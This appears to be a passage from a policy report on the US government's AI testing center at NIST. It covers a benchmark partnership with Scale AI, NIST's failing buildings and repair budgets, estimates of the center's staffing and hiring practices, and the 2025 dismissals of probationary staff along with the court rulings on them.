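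Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, argues that this leaves the government in charge. Officials chose chemistry as the subject, and he says the government has to analyze the results and make any policy decisions. The questions are also private, so developers cannot train their models on them, which is an advantage over public benchmarks. Fenkell says Scale could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about.

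The argument against the partnership is that Scale has its own interests. It sells testing services to private companies as well as to the government, and it gains if an official body adopts its benchmarks. In June 2025, four months after the partnership was announced, Meta, which develops AI models that the center might want to test, bought 49% of Scale. Even if Scale never favors a customer or an owner, it knows the test questions and wrote the standard for a good answer, and rival developers have to trust it with both.

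Officials' choice of subject does little to answer this objection. The center would be better protected if it checked the questions, controlled the private set and ran the test itself before relying on a result. Even if a company donates the benchmark, the center needs its own chemists and engineers to check the questions, and it has to pay them from the budget that the donation was supposed to relieve.

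## NIST's buildings and the facilities budget

Most of NIST's buildings fail the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition, and the agency has estimated that its overdue repairs would cost more than $1.1 billion. Since FY2023, Congress has provided between $87.8 million and $130.0 million a year for maintenance and repairs. The poor condition of the buildings clearly harms NIST's laboratories, but there is very little evidence that it hinders CAISI, which tests software and can rent the computers it needs.

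### The condition of the campuses

NIST's main campuses are in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. The government broke ground in Boulder in 1951 and in Gaithersburg in 1961, and many of the original buildings are still in use. Laboratories take up about 80% of the space.

At Congress's direction, NIST commissioned a study of both campuses from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. According to the resulting report, *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023), 63% of the research buildings and 69% of the other buildings failed the department's standard. NIST's advisory committee had called the funding for facilities "alarming" and "critical" as early as 2002, long before the center was created.

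According to the National Academies, members of Congress said at a House hearing that 86% of NIST's staff worked in buildings in poor condition. In its FY2025 budget submission, NIST quotes a narrower estimate from its facilities office, that 86% of technical staff worked in laboratories in poor or critical condition. Both figures predate the center, so neither covers its staff.

Failing utilities cause many of the problems with NIST's buildings. Boulder loses power about once a month. The central plant that heats and cools the Gaithersburg campus was designed to last 50 years and is now more than 60 years old. Water and steam pipes leak 50,000 to 70,000 gallons a day. The plant has backup generators, but they don't power the laboratories. In the summer of 2022, the system shut down for several weeks. Cooling was 40% below normal in July and August, so many laboratories and offices got hotter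 than 90°F (32°C).

A sentence about electricity in the study's summary also describes Gaithersburg's "entire system" as offline for a month. This is probably the same failure, because NIST's account mentions several weeks without environmental controls but no month-long power cut.

In March 2024 the Washington Post reported leaks, mold, power cuts and poor internet at NIST. Official documents also describe leaks and power cuts, and in the same month NIST asked for money to continue replacing its "antiquated IT infrastructure".

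Laboratory staff told the National Academies that they lost 10% to 40% of their working time, and typically 20%, to problems with the buildings. These estimates may be too high, but the study also gives specific cases. Dry air in an unrenovated room repeatedly delayed deliveries of radiation detectors to two national laboratories. A prize-winning quantum experiment was delayed 18 months for lack of a suitable room. When a laboratory flooded, NIST lost a balance that had helped to redefine the kilogram. The buildings have also been dangerous. After someone died in a fall in autumn 2022, NIST started putting safety rails on its roofs.

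### The backlog and the cost of modernization

Estimates of the cost of NIST's overdue repairs vary. Members of Congress cited $500 million at the House hearing. Kent Rochford, who served on the National Academies' committee, put the backlog at $834 million in February 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*. NIST later put it at more than $1.1 billion in its FY2025 and FY2026 budget submissions.

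The latest official figure, $678 million, is lower, but it doesn't show that the backlog has shrunk because it covers only "mission-critical" maintenance, the first group of repairs that NIST wants to make. Anita Vanek, then the agency's acting head of management resources, gave the figure in *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness* (2026).

Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023) reported that clearing the $834 million backlog would only return NIST's buildings to their original condition. Even when everything in it works, a laboratory from the 1960s lacks the control over temperature and humidity that much of today's measurement research needs.

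The National Academies therefore supported a plan with two annual sums, both in 2022 dollars:

- $120 million to $150 million for maintenance and repairs
- $300 million to $400 million for major renovations and new buildings, for at least 12 years

Together they come to between $420 million and $550 million a year. Will Thomas of the American Institute of Physics reported that the plan would more than triple NIST's construction and maintenance budget at the time. That budget has since been as low as $87.8 million, and the plan would require about five or six times that amount. The renovation part consists of 30 projects costing $5.125 billion in total, which would take almost 13 years even at $400 million a year.

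The National Academies thought the maintenance sum might be much too low and recommended starting at $150 million. NIST's estimates for individual projects were preliminary. Replacing Gaithersburg's underground pipes and cables, for example, could cost from $700 million to $900 million.

### What Congress provided for repairs

NIST's construction account (CRF) funds repairs to the agency's own buildings and earmarks for outside construction projects. NIST can't spend the earmarked money on its own repairs. The table lists the two separately, using figures from NIST's budget submissions and Szakal.

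| Fiscal year | NIST's own repairs, $ million | Earmarks, $ million | Total, $ million | Earmarked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 130.0 | 332.3 | 462.3 | 72% |
| 2024 | 87.8 | 80.2 | 168.0 | 48% |
| 2025 | 87.8 | 0 | 87.8 | 0% |
| 2026 | 128.0 | 257.9 | 385.9 | 67% |
| 2027 (request) | 87.8 | 0 | 87.8 | 0% |

The construction account's totals are a poor guide to the state of NIST's buildings. In FY2024, when Congress cut NIST's regular budget by about a tenth, the account fell by 64%, but the money for NIST's own repairs fell by 32%. In FY2026 the account more than quadrupled to $386 million, while NIST's repair money rose by 46%. NIST could spend only about a third of the $386 million on its own facilities.

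Earmarks also create some work for NIST, which passes most of the money on as grants. Its FY2026 budget includes four positions for managing these projects, two for contract specialists and two for construction grants specialists.

Much of the repair money goes to costs that recur every year, such as facilities staff salaries and maintenance contracts. Vanek put these at $53 million, which left $34 million for the backlog in FY2025 and $75 million in FY2026. In the same month, Szakal put them at about $57 million, which would leave $71 million for FY2026. By either estimate, the money for backlog repairs roughly doubled in FY2026. NIST planned to spend $27 million of it on the utility plants at the two campuses and most of the rest on fixing the problems most likely to stop research.

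Vanek counted the $128 million for FY2026 as meeting the National Academies' target for maintenance, but it does so only if inflation is ignored. The target range starts at $120 million in 2022 dollars, which would be about $130 million by 2026 if prices rose by 2% a year. NIST is far below the target for major renovations, for which it last received money in 2018.

The improvement may also last only one year. NIST's FY2027 request returns repairs to $87.8 million, and the House version of the bill had the same amount in June 2026, according to Szakal. After $53.8 million in annual operating costs, NIST would have $33.9 million for projects:

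| Project | $ million |
|---|---|
| Automatic climate controls in the Advanced Measurement Laboratory | 8.6 |
| Other heating, ventilation and air conditioning | 7.7 |
| Emergency repairs | 5.5 |
| Elevators | 5.5 |
| Roofs and exterior waterproofing | 4.0 |
| Fire alarms and other safety work | 2.6 |

NIST would delay less urgent projects and spread others over more years. The $678 million of mission-critical repairs would take 20 years at $33.9 million a year, even if nothing else broke, compared with about nine years at the FY2026 rate.

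Lack of money seems to be what limits these repairs. In FY2025 NIST committed $88.6 million to maintenance and repairs, slightly more than that year's appropriation, by using some money from earlier years, while it left a quarter of its AI appropriation uncommitted. More money for repairs would probably have led quickly to more repairs, but it is less certain that more money for AI would have led quickly to more AI work.

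### Building 245

The project at Building 245 in Gaithersburg exceeds the repair budget on its own. The building dates from 1964 and houses the laboratories where NIST maintains the country's measurement standards for radiation and radioactivity. Hospitals, the nuclear industry and homeland security agencies depend on these standards.

In March 2024 NIST requested $178.3 million to finish modernizing the building. Earlier appropriations had paid for a new wing and the modernization of an old one. The new money would pay for the underground laboratories, another wing and the remaining utilities and safety systems. NIST said the cost was high because construction prices had risen, supplies were late, and workers had found unexpected radiation and asbestos contamination. NIST had already stopped some gamma-ray calibrations because of the building's condition.

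NIST requested twice as much for this one building as it received for all its repairs in FY2024. The building made up 57% of the $311.5 million that NIST requested for construction in FY2025, and the same money would have funded the center at $10 million a year for almost 18 years.

Congress provided no money for major renovations in FY2025. NIST dropped the project from its FY2026 request, and neither the FY2026 law nor the FY2027 request funds major renovations. The FY2027 request does include some waterproofing and elevator work for the Radiation Physics Laboratory, which appears to be the same building.

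In March 2026 Vanek still listed Building 245 as a priority, but ranked it below the Gaithersburg utility plant. The order makes sense because a renovated laboratory is of little use without reliable power and cooling. Because NIST lacked the money to finish Building 245, it had to set aside $2 million for a new electrical supply to a robotics building.

### Whether the buildings hold the center back

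NIST's researchers typically report losing a fifth of their time to bad buildings. The National Academies collected those estimates from people who work with sensitive instruments and lose time recalibrating, cleaning and repairing them. The center's staff mostly write and run software, so the 20% figure can't be assumed to apply to them. If it did, the lost time would be worth about $2 million a year.

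#### Power and networks

NIST has well-documented power cuts and old networks, and both could interrupt the center's work. There is no public record of the center losing or postponing a test because of either.

However, CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, is direct evidence that the center can run tests on computers elsewhere. The evaluation used cloud-based H200 and B200 chips, which are powerful Nvidia AI processors. If those chips were in a commercial data center, as seems likely, a power cut in Gaithersburg would not have stopped them. Staff would still have needed a connection to start the tests and read the results, but they could have used one somewhere else.

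The cost of renting computing power comes out of the center's budget. When the Institute for Progress estimated the cost of the center's assigned tasks, it included staff, computing and contracts, and none of its main headings was for buildings. The center could therefore lack the money to rent enough computing power even if every NIST building were in perfect condition.

#### Secure rooms

Classified work is harder to move because it needs approved rooms and networks, and ordinary cloud services are not enough. This became more important in May 2026, when the center signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

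It is not publicly known where those environments are or whether the center has enough of them. It could use another agency's rooms, in which case the state of NIST's campuses would hardly matter. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger center and argues that it would need dedicated high-security computing facilities. That is a reason to plan for such facilities if the center grows, but it isn't evidence that a lack of them is delaying tests now.

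A shortage of secure rooms is still the most plausible way for NIST's buildings to limit the center, because renting ordinary computers, letting people work from home, or fixing leaking roofs and pipes would not solve it. The center would need new or specially converted space, and NIST has had no money for major construction since 2018. The repair budget could pay for a small conversion, but the project would compete with fire alarms and cooling systems for funding.

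#### Offices

The center's staff need office space, and NIST's non-research buildings are in slightly worse condition than its research buildings. The National Academies found that poor facilities make it harder for NIST to recruit and keep good people, which could matter for the center because it competes with AI companies for staff.

But that finding is about NIST as a whole. NIST does not appear to publish which buildings the center uses, so the center's offices could be in good or bad condition. There is also no public evidence that anyone turned down a job at the center, or left one, because of the buildings. Pay is probably a bigger obstacle for most AI specialists.

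#### Competition for money

NIST pays for building repairs from its Construction of Research Facilities (CRF) account and funds CAISI from its Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) account, so repair costs do not directly reduce what CAISI can spend on testing.

The same subcommittees fund both accounts and could favor one over the other, but there is no simple trade-off between them. In FY2026, funding rose for both repairs and NIST's AI work but fell for the laboratories as a whole. The FY2027 request would cut repairs and more than double the center's funding, but it would also cut most other NIST programs, so the center's increase would not come from repairs in particular.

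According to the National Academies, NIST pays to operate its buildings with an internal charge on spending from the laboratory account and other programs, and it has relied on this charge more heavily over time. Operating costs include utilities, cleaning and security. The center presumably pays its share, so inefficient buildings could slightly reduce what its budget buys. Each percentage point of the charge would take about $100,000 from a $10 million program, or roughly half the salary and benefits of a senior scientist. NIST does not publish how much the center pays.

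Repairing the campuses would therefore be an expensive and indirect way to help the center. Another $10 million would cover less than 1% of NIST's repair backlog, but it would double the center's usual annual funding.

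## How many people worked there and how they were hired

NIST does not appear to have published a headcount for the center in any year from 2024 to 2026. As a rough estimate from the budget, $10 million a year would support between 16 and 29 people, probably about 20. Most of the center's known job notices used a fast-track hiring procedure, and all of those with a published salary offered less than $200,000 a year.

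### The published figures

In April 2024 the center had at least seven people, all in senior roles. In the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Raimondo named Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, along with four other senior staff. They joined Elizabeth Kelly, the director, and Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer. The announcement didn't cover anyone below that level, so the center may have had more staff. Some of the seven may have been on loan from other employers.

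For 2025 there seems to be no count of the center's own staff, official or otherwise.

The sources give no headcount for 2026, but according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the UK's AI Security Institute had more than three times the center's staff and almost six times its funding. The article doesn't give either office's headcount or mention whether contractors count. Its funding ratio is roughly consistent with the ABC News report in November that the center had one-eighth of the UK institute's funding, because Transformer counted $15 million for the center, including money from the Technology Modernization Fund, while ABC News counted only the $10 million appropriation. ABC News also called the center "tiny" and mentioned departures, without saying how many people had left or remained.

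An aggregator website lists 20 to 30 employees. No official statement, congressional testimony or established news report seems to support that figure. The center could afford about that many people, but the figure is too poorly sourced to cite as a headcount.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 7 people | Named leaders only |
| FY2025 | 67 FTEs, 81 positions | Federal staff for all of NIST's AI work |
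| FY2026, planned | 82 FTEs, 93 positions | Federal staff for all of NIST's AI work |
| July 2026 | Less than a third of the UK institute's staff | Not defined |
| Undated | 20 to 30 employees | Not defined, and no reliable source |

### NIST's AI staff as an upper limit

The two rows for all of NIST's AI work come from the agency's AI budget line. They give an upper limit on the number of federal employees at the center, unless NIST paid some of them from another line. The true number must be much lower, because most of the line's money goes to other AI work at NIST.

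The limit applies only to employees, so the center could also have contractors, guest researchers and people on loan working in its offices.

The AI line gained 12 positions in FY2026. It was the only part of the laboratory account to gain any, and the account as a whole lost 225. NIST expected the AI line to stay at 93 positions in FY2027 but to rise by four FTEs, to 86, because some people who started during FY2026 would then work a full year.

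These numbers would fit a plan to fill the 12 new positions about four months into FY2026. Twelve people who start at the end of January add eight FTEs in the first year and 12 in the second, a difference of four. NIST advertised jobs at the center between December 2025 and February 2026, so some of the 12 positions were probably there, but NIST has not published how many.

### What $10 million buys

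The simplest way to estimate the center's staff is to divide its budget by the cost of one person. IFP puts that cost at about $350,000, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8. The multiplier reflects what NIST's laboratories spend on their own operations, including benefits, supplies and equipment, for each dollar of salary. At that cost, $10 million pays for about 29 people.

This headcount is too high for an office that tests AI models, because the $350,000 per person leaves out most outside contracts and the computing that tests require. IFP adds 10% for other overhead, then 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing. Each person then costs about $454,000, so $10 million pays for 22 people.

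NIST's FY2027 budget request implies a lower number. NIST requested $16.053 million to expand the center, with 34 new positions that would provide 25 FTEs in the first year. At that rate, about $642,000 per FTE, $10 million would pay for about 16 people.

Pay and benefits make up only $5.1 million of the requested increase, or 32%. The rest includes:

- $3.0 million for research and development contracts
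- $2.1 million for other services from outside the government
- $1.9 million for communications and utilities
- $1.8 million for equipment

NIST does not list computing separately. It is probably spread across several of these categories.

The estimate of 16 people may be a little low for a normal year, because NIST assumed that vacancies and late starts would reduce staff time by a quarter in the first year. If it later filled all 34 positions for a full year with the same total budget, the cost per person would fall to $472,000, and $10 million would pay for about 21 people, close to the 22 from IFP's fuller calculation.

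| What the cost includes | Cost per person | People for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits only, at NIST's FY2027 rates | $203,000 | 49 |
| IFP's basic cost | $350,000 | 29 |
| IFP's cost with overhead, contracts and computing | $454,000 | 22 |
| NIST's FY2027 request, all positions filled | $472,000 | 21 |
| NIST's FY2027 request, first year | $642,000 | 16 |

NIST's existing AI work costs about as much per person as the request assumes. In FY2025 the agency committed $38.2 million and 67 FTEs to AI, or about $570,000 per FTE. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 17 or 18 people.

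An estimate of about 20 is therefore reasonable for a year in which the center spends its full $10 million. That is well above the institute's seven leaders in April 2024, far below the 67 to 82 FTEs in all of NIST's AI work, and at the bottom of the unsourced range of 20 to 30.

The real number could be lower if NIST spent less than the $10 million ceiling, or higher because NIST also committed $4.8 million from its Technology Modernization Fund award in FY2025. That would pay for another seven to 14 people at the costs above, although NIST may have used the money for contracts instead.

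The center has a staff of about 20, so losing a few people matters a lot. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams, covering agent security, real-world use of AI, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, the most advanced models, and partnerships. If a few of the 20 are leaders and support staff, each team would have two or three people. In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. Three people would be about 15% of the staff.

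The careers page also lists offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco but none on NIST's campuses in Gaithersburg and Boulder, so the leaks and power cuts there are even less likely to affect the center's daily work.

### Direct hire

In ordinary competitive hiring, a federal agency advertises a job, scores and ranks the applicants, and gives preference to military veterans. This can take months. With direct-hire authority, an agency still has to advertise the job, but it can choose any qualified applicant without ranking them or applying the veterans' preference. The authority is for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates.

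NIST used direct-hire authority to recruit a research scientist for the center's Applied Systems team, which studies AI in real workplaces. It used the same authority to recruit a cyber expert, a biology evaluator and agent security researchers. The practice predates the Trump administration. NIST's *Management and Program Analyst (AI) Job in Washington, DC* (2024) advertised for an AI safety analyst, apparently at the center, under the same authority. Applications were open from 30 October to 6 November 2024.

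Direct hire removes some steps but leaves many federal requirements in place. For example, NIST classified the research scientist job as an IT specialist post, and applicants had to show IT-related experience, including customer service, and could not use a degree to qualify. They also needed a record of peer-reviewed publications and an advanced understanding of generative AI. NIST would read only the first two pages of a résumé. The person hired would have to pass a drug test and file an annual confidential financial disclosure report.

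The job was also less secure than federal work usually is. It appears to have had a fixed term, since NIST could extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. NIST could also require a one-year trial period, after which the employee would lose the job unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest.

### Pay bands and the special authority for experts

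Most federal office workers are on the General Schedule (GS), a pay scale with 15 grades and fixed steps within each grade. NIST has its own pay system, with a few broad bands and raises that depend on performance. Scientists and engineers are in the ZP bands. ZP-III corresponds to about GS-12, ZP-IV goes up to about GS-14, and ZP-V is roughly GS-15. Broad bands let a manager offer a strong candidate more money without creating a more senior job, but they don't raise the maximum salary by much.

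Salary ranges are public for four of the jobs. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* lists the research scientist's range, and NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* and *AI Standards Architect* list the ranges for two others.

| Job | Advertised | Salary range |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety analyst | October 2024 | $99,200 to $153,354 |
| AI research scientist | December 2025 | $120,579 to $195,200 |
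| Member of technical staff | February 2026 | $121,785 to $197,200 |
| AI standards architect | February 2026 | $85,447 to $187,093 |

The research scientist could work in Washington or San Francisco, and NIST gave the same salary range for both.

Most new staff could not expect the maximum. In its FY2027 request, NIST budgeted $143,913 for each ZP-IV job and $169,279 for each ZP-V job, and it planned twice as many ZP-IV jobs. The average for all the requested positions, including administrative ones, was about $145,500. IFP's cost model uses $195,200, a third more, because IFP thinks the center's scientists and engineers need at least a GS-15 salary.

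IFP thinks even the top GS-15 salary is too low for senior researchers and team leaders. It says the center could pay them more through NIST's senior scientific and professional posts, which have a separate pay scale, or through the excepted service, a category of federal jobs outside the normal competitive hiring rules. There is no public count of how many people at the center, if any, hold such posts.

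NIST also has a special authority to hire "critical technical experts". Such authorities usually let an agency appoint a limited number of specialists outside the normal rules and pay them more than the standard scale allows. This suits a small technical office, where a few exceptional hires can make a large difference. The authority is temporary, but a bill Senator Todd Young introduced in February 2026 would extend it through 2035, according to the unofficial summary on congress.wiki.

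None of the center's known job notices mentions this authority. The center may still have used it, because an agency may be able to recruit an expert under special rules without posting an ordinary notice.

### People on loan

The center can also temporarily borrow employees from other federal agencies, who are called detailees. On a non-reimbursable detail, the home agency keeps paying the salary, so the center gets a worker at almost no cost. But the home agency can call the detailee back, and it has little reason to lend its best AI expert when it is short of AI experts itself.

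The center already works closely with agencies that could lend it staff. According to NIST, it chairs a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, whose other members include the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. These agencies have nuclear, cyber and biological expertise that an office of about 20 could not maintain alone. The experts who contribute through the taskforce are not necessarily detailees, and most of them probably stay in their own offices.

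The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a federal agency borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits, normally for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. The borrowed person can stay on the home institution's payroll, and the agency can reimburse all, some or none of the salary. A professor can therefore join the center without giving up a permanent job. The law does not cover companies, so the center could not use it to borrow an engineer from OpenAI or Google.

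The number of people the center has borrowed by either method is not public. An office that has to test new models every few months would have trouble relying on borrowed staff, because a loan works better for a single project, such as designing a biology test, than for running the same tests on each new model.

### The call for outside experts

On 19 December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to get in touch about federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. The center, which described itself as "a startup within government", wanted software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity specialists, computational biologists and people who knew how to measure AI systems in real settings.

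The call is sometimes dated to March 2026, probably because the trade site ExecutiveGov covered it then. Its article, Smith's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (2026), correctly gives the December date.

People who wanted the research scientist job had to apply on the government's jobs website. Filling in the center's form did not count as an application. The vacancy was open from 4 to 29 December. NIST announced it on the same day as the call, and anyone who first heard of it then had 10 days to apply.

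The center can use guest researchers to get around its limits on pay and positions, since another organization can pay them. The Applied Systems team also takes part in the National Academies' research associateship program, which has application rounds in February and August. These visitors add expertise at little cost, but they usually come to do their own research, so the center might still lack people for routine testing. Their independence is also a concern if their employer develops AI models or sells tests for them.

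The hiring push seems to have been short. In March 2026 NIST was still asking its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster. By 30 September, the careers page listed each of the six teams as "not hiring at this time". NIST gave no reason. It may have filled the positions it had or been waiting for a larger budget. The pause could also have begun before 30 September, because NIST updated the page around the time it adopted the center's new name.

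### Industry pay and short tours of duty

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports his explanation that recruiting for government is hard in general, and that hiring people who can test advanced AI is harder still because they could easily earn more in the private sector.

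Neither Kratsios nor IFP estimates the pay gap. It is hard to measure because AI companies often pay partly in shares, whose value can rise enormously, while the center can offer only a salary and federal benefits. For an experienced researcher, the gap is probably much larger than the $27,000 added by a raise from $170,000 to $197,000.

Kratsios's answer is to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", a military term for a fixed period of service. This is sensible because someone who wouldn't accept a government salary for a whole career might accept it for two years, especially in return for early access to unreleased models and a chance to influence national policy. The government would get people who know how the newest systems work, and would replace them before their knowledge went out of date. Kratsios added that this also requires money.

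Some evidence suggests that the work itself attracts good people. Transformer reported a widespread view that the center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and gave Christiano as an example. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, and he was still at the center more than two years after Raimondo announced his appointment. But he is one well-known researcher, and his case doesn't show how easily the center fills its other jobs.

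One of the two main drawbacks of short tours is conflict of interest. An expert who plans to return to industry may be testing the models of a future employer. The annual disclosure report helps with investments the expert already owns, but much less with a job offer that hasn't come yet.

The other drawback is turnover. If 20 people each stay for two years, an average of 10 leave every year. The center would have to recruit constantly, and each departure could take away half of a team's knowledge of how a test works. Hiring some permanent staff alongside those on short tours would reduce the problem, but the permanent staff would have to accept government pay for much longer.

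The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes moving some of the work from the civil service to a federally funded research and development center, which the government pays for but an outside organization runs. Such a laboratory could compete with AI companies for staff because federal pay scales would not apply. Each employee would cost more, so at $10 million a year it would have fewer staff than CAISI has now.

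Tours of duty would also make the center's staff easier to dismiss. With two-year tours, about half would be in their first year at any time, and many could still be on probation or in a trial period.

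## The 2025 dismissals of probationary staff

In February 2025 Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 probationary employees, which would have removed nearly everyone at the AI Safety Institute. On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73. Nobody has published how many of the 73 worked at the institute, but probably none or almost none did. NIST as a whole lost more than 700 people in 2025, apparently mostly through resignations and retirements.

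### Why a new office had the most to lose

On 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, told departments to list their probationary employees. OPM wrote in its email that departments "should promptly determine whether those employees should be retained", according to States Newsroom's *Fired fed workers won their jobs back, but many linger* (2025).

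This approach selected people by how recently they had started their jobs, so it would have removed a much larger share of the institute's staff than of NIST's. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees, according to Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025), so the 497 were about one in seven. Dean Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) that "virtually all" of the institute's staff were on probation, and that OPM's memo would have been an existential threat to it.

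Hiring experienced civil servants would not have solved the problem because, as Ball points out, probation can also apply to people who transfer between agencies or are promoted into management.

### The forecast and the outcome

Axios' *Scoop*, from 19 February, gave the figure of 497 and said the institute "is gutted". Elizabeth Kelly, its director, had left earlier that month. Many of the other threatened jobs were in the offices that carry out the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor manufacturing and research.

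| | Forecast, 19 February | Outcome, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| All of NIST | 497 people | 73 people |
| CHIPS offices | 57% of incentives staff and 67% of research staff | 42 people |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 74 people | Apparently none |
| AI Safety Institute | "Gutted" | No published number |

Axios gave no number for the institute. Its sources expected NIST to dismiss every probationary employee, and if that had happened, "gutted" would have been accurate. On the same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported more cautiously that the institute "could also face cuts". It said some employees had already received verbal notice, but officials had not decided how many people to dismiss.

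The caution was justified, since Commerce dismissed 73 people, only about 15% of the number forecast. Axios reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff.

Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same totals but describes the 42 as people hired under provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act. Those provisions let NIST recruit scientists and engineers, which is hard to reconcile with Axios's statement about technical staff. Nextgov also quotes a dismissed employee who said two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had gone. If 42 people were two-thirds, the CHIPS offices would have had only 63 employees to manage about $50 billion. The employee may have meant the research office alone, where Axios had forecast a cut of 67%.

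### Whether anyone at the institute lost a job

It is not known how many of the 73 worked at the institute. If Axios is right that 42 were in the CHIPS offices, at most 31 did. If Axios is also right that no technical staff were included, any institute staff among the 73 worked in administration, policy or another support role. Ball, writing three days after the dismissals, said the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition". His account is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests the institute lost few staff or none.

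Axios reports that Commerce kept some CHIPS employees because the government was still paying out money to companies, but gives no reason for the other groups that stayed. Neither Commerce nor NIST seems to have explained why the technical staff stayed, though there are a few plausible reasons.

On 27 February, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had no authority to make other agencies dismiss people. The ruling did not bind the Commerce Department directly, but it may have made the department more careful about whom it dismissed. Only on 4 March, a day after Commerce had acted, did OPM revise its memo to say that it was not directing dismissals.

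Another is that Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, valued NIST's AI work. At his confirmation hearing, he said that NIST's scientists "understand AI technology", and he supported voluntary standards for AI. Dismissing the people who would write and test those standards would have hindered his plans.

Outside pressure may have helped too. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked for exceptions on 19 February, and three House Democrats wrote to Lutnick on 25 February. The industry groups' letters in Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) are dated 6 and 10 March, too late to have affected the decision.

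### The court orders

Two lawsuits challenged the government-wide dismissals, one in California before Judge William Alsup and one in Maryland before Judge James Bredar. Only Bredar's orders covered the Commerce Department, which includes NIST.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Effect on Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Alsup rules that OPM cannot order dismissals at other agencies | None directly |
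| 13 March | Alsup orders six agencies to offer people their jobs back | None |
| 13 March | Bredar orders 18 agencies to reinstate people temporarily | Covers Commerce |
| 17 March | Commerce puts dismissed staff on paid leave | 764 people |
| 1 April | Bredar issues a longer-lasting order to 20 agencies | Covers people who live or work in the states that sued |
| 8 April | The Supreme Court suspends Alsup's order | None |
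| 9 April | An appeals court suspends Bredar's order | Commerce can dismiss people again |

Bredar found that the government had given no advance notice and had not assessed the employees individually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Workers at 18 Agencies Reinstated in Court Blow to Trump* (2025). He concluded that the dismissals were really large-scale layoffs, which have their own legal procedure.

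Commerce had dismissed 791 of its roughly 9,000 probationary employees by 3 March, according to court filings cited in CBS News' *Court records show how many federal workers were fired and rehired*. That total should include the 73 from NIST. The department had already brought back 27 people because it needed them, and it told the other 764 that they were reinstated. The filings do not show whether any of the 27 came from NIST.

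The 764 employees began receiving their salaries again but were placed on leave. Commerce planned to return them to full duty within a week. In the California case, Alsup objected to agencies putting people on leave en masse, because it did not restore the services his order was meant to restore.

Bredar's April order was narrower but probably still covered most of NIST's dismissed staff. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Trump Administration for Mass Firings* (2025) lists Maryland, Colorado, California and the District of Columbia among the plaintiffs. NIST's two campuses and the center's offices in Washington and San Francisco are in those places. Employees who lived in Virginia, which did not sue, were covered if they worked in Maryland.

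The protection lasted eight days, until the appeals court ended it on 9 April. Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers* (2025) reports that this left fired employees largely in the same position as before it began. Douglas and Volcovici of Reuters saw a memo in which Commerce's acting general counsel told staff at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the department's weather and ocean agency, that their dismissals again took effect from the original date. The memo came from the department's lawyer, so NIST's staff probably received the same treatment, but the Reuters report does not mention them.

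*Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a court later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not require reinstatement for many of the people affected. No public count shows how many of the 73 employees NIST dismissed eventually returned.

### Resignations, retirements and the hiring freeze

More than 700 people left NIST in 2025, and its staff shrank by 17%, according to Zhang's figures from OPM. The 73 dismissals were about a tenth of those departures. NIST completed no reductions in force, the formal layoffs in which an agency eliminates jobs.

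On 28 January 2025 the administration offered most federal workers a deferred resignation, which let them stop working, keep their full pay until 30 September, and then leave. Those about to retire could stay on the payroll until the end of December. Commerce approved 1,641 people for the program, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), but Zhang reports that only about 80 people at NIST used it. Deferred resignations made up about one in nine of NIST's departures, compared with about half across the government.

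Commerce also lost 882 people to early retirement between April and June 2025 because of layoffs or reorganization, according to GAO, which does not say how many were at NIST.

Replacing these people was difficult because Trump had frozen most federal hiring in January. Commerce's hiring almost stopped in the spring:

| Commerce hires | January to March 2025 | April to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 846 | 105 |
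| Professional occupations | 435 | 10 at most |
| Career-conditional, probationary or trial appointments | 513 | 0 |

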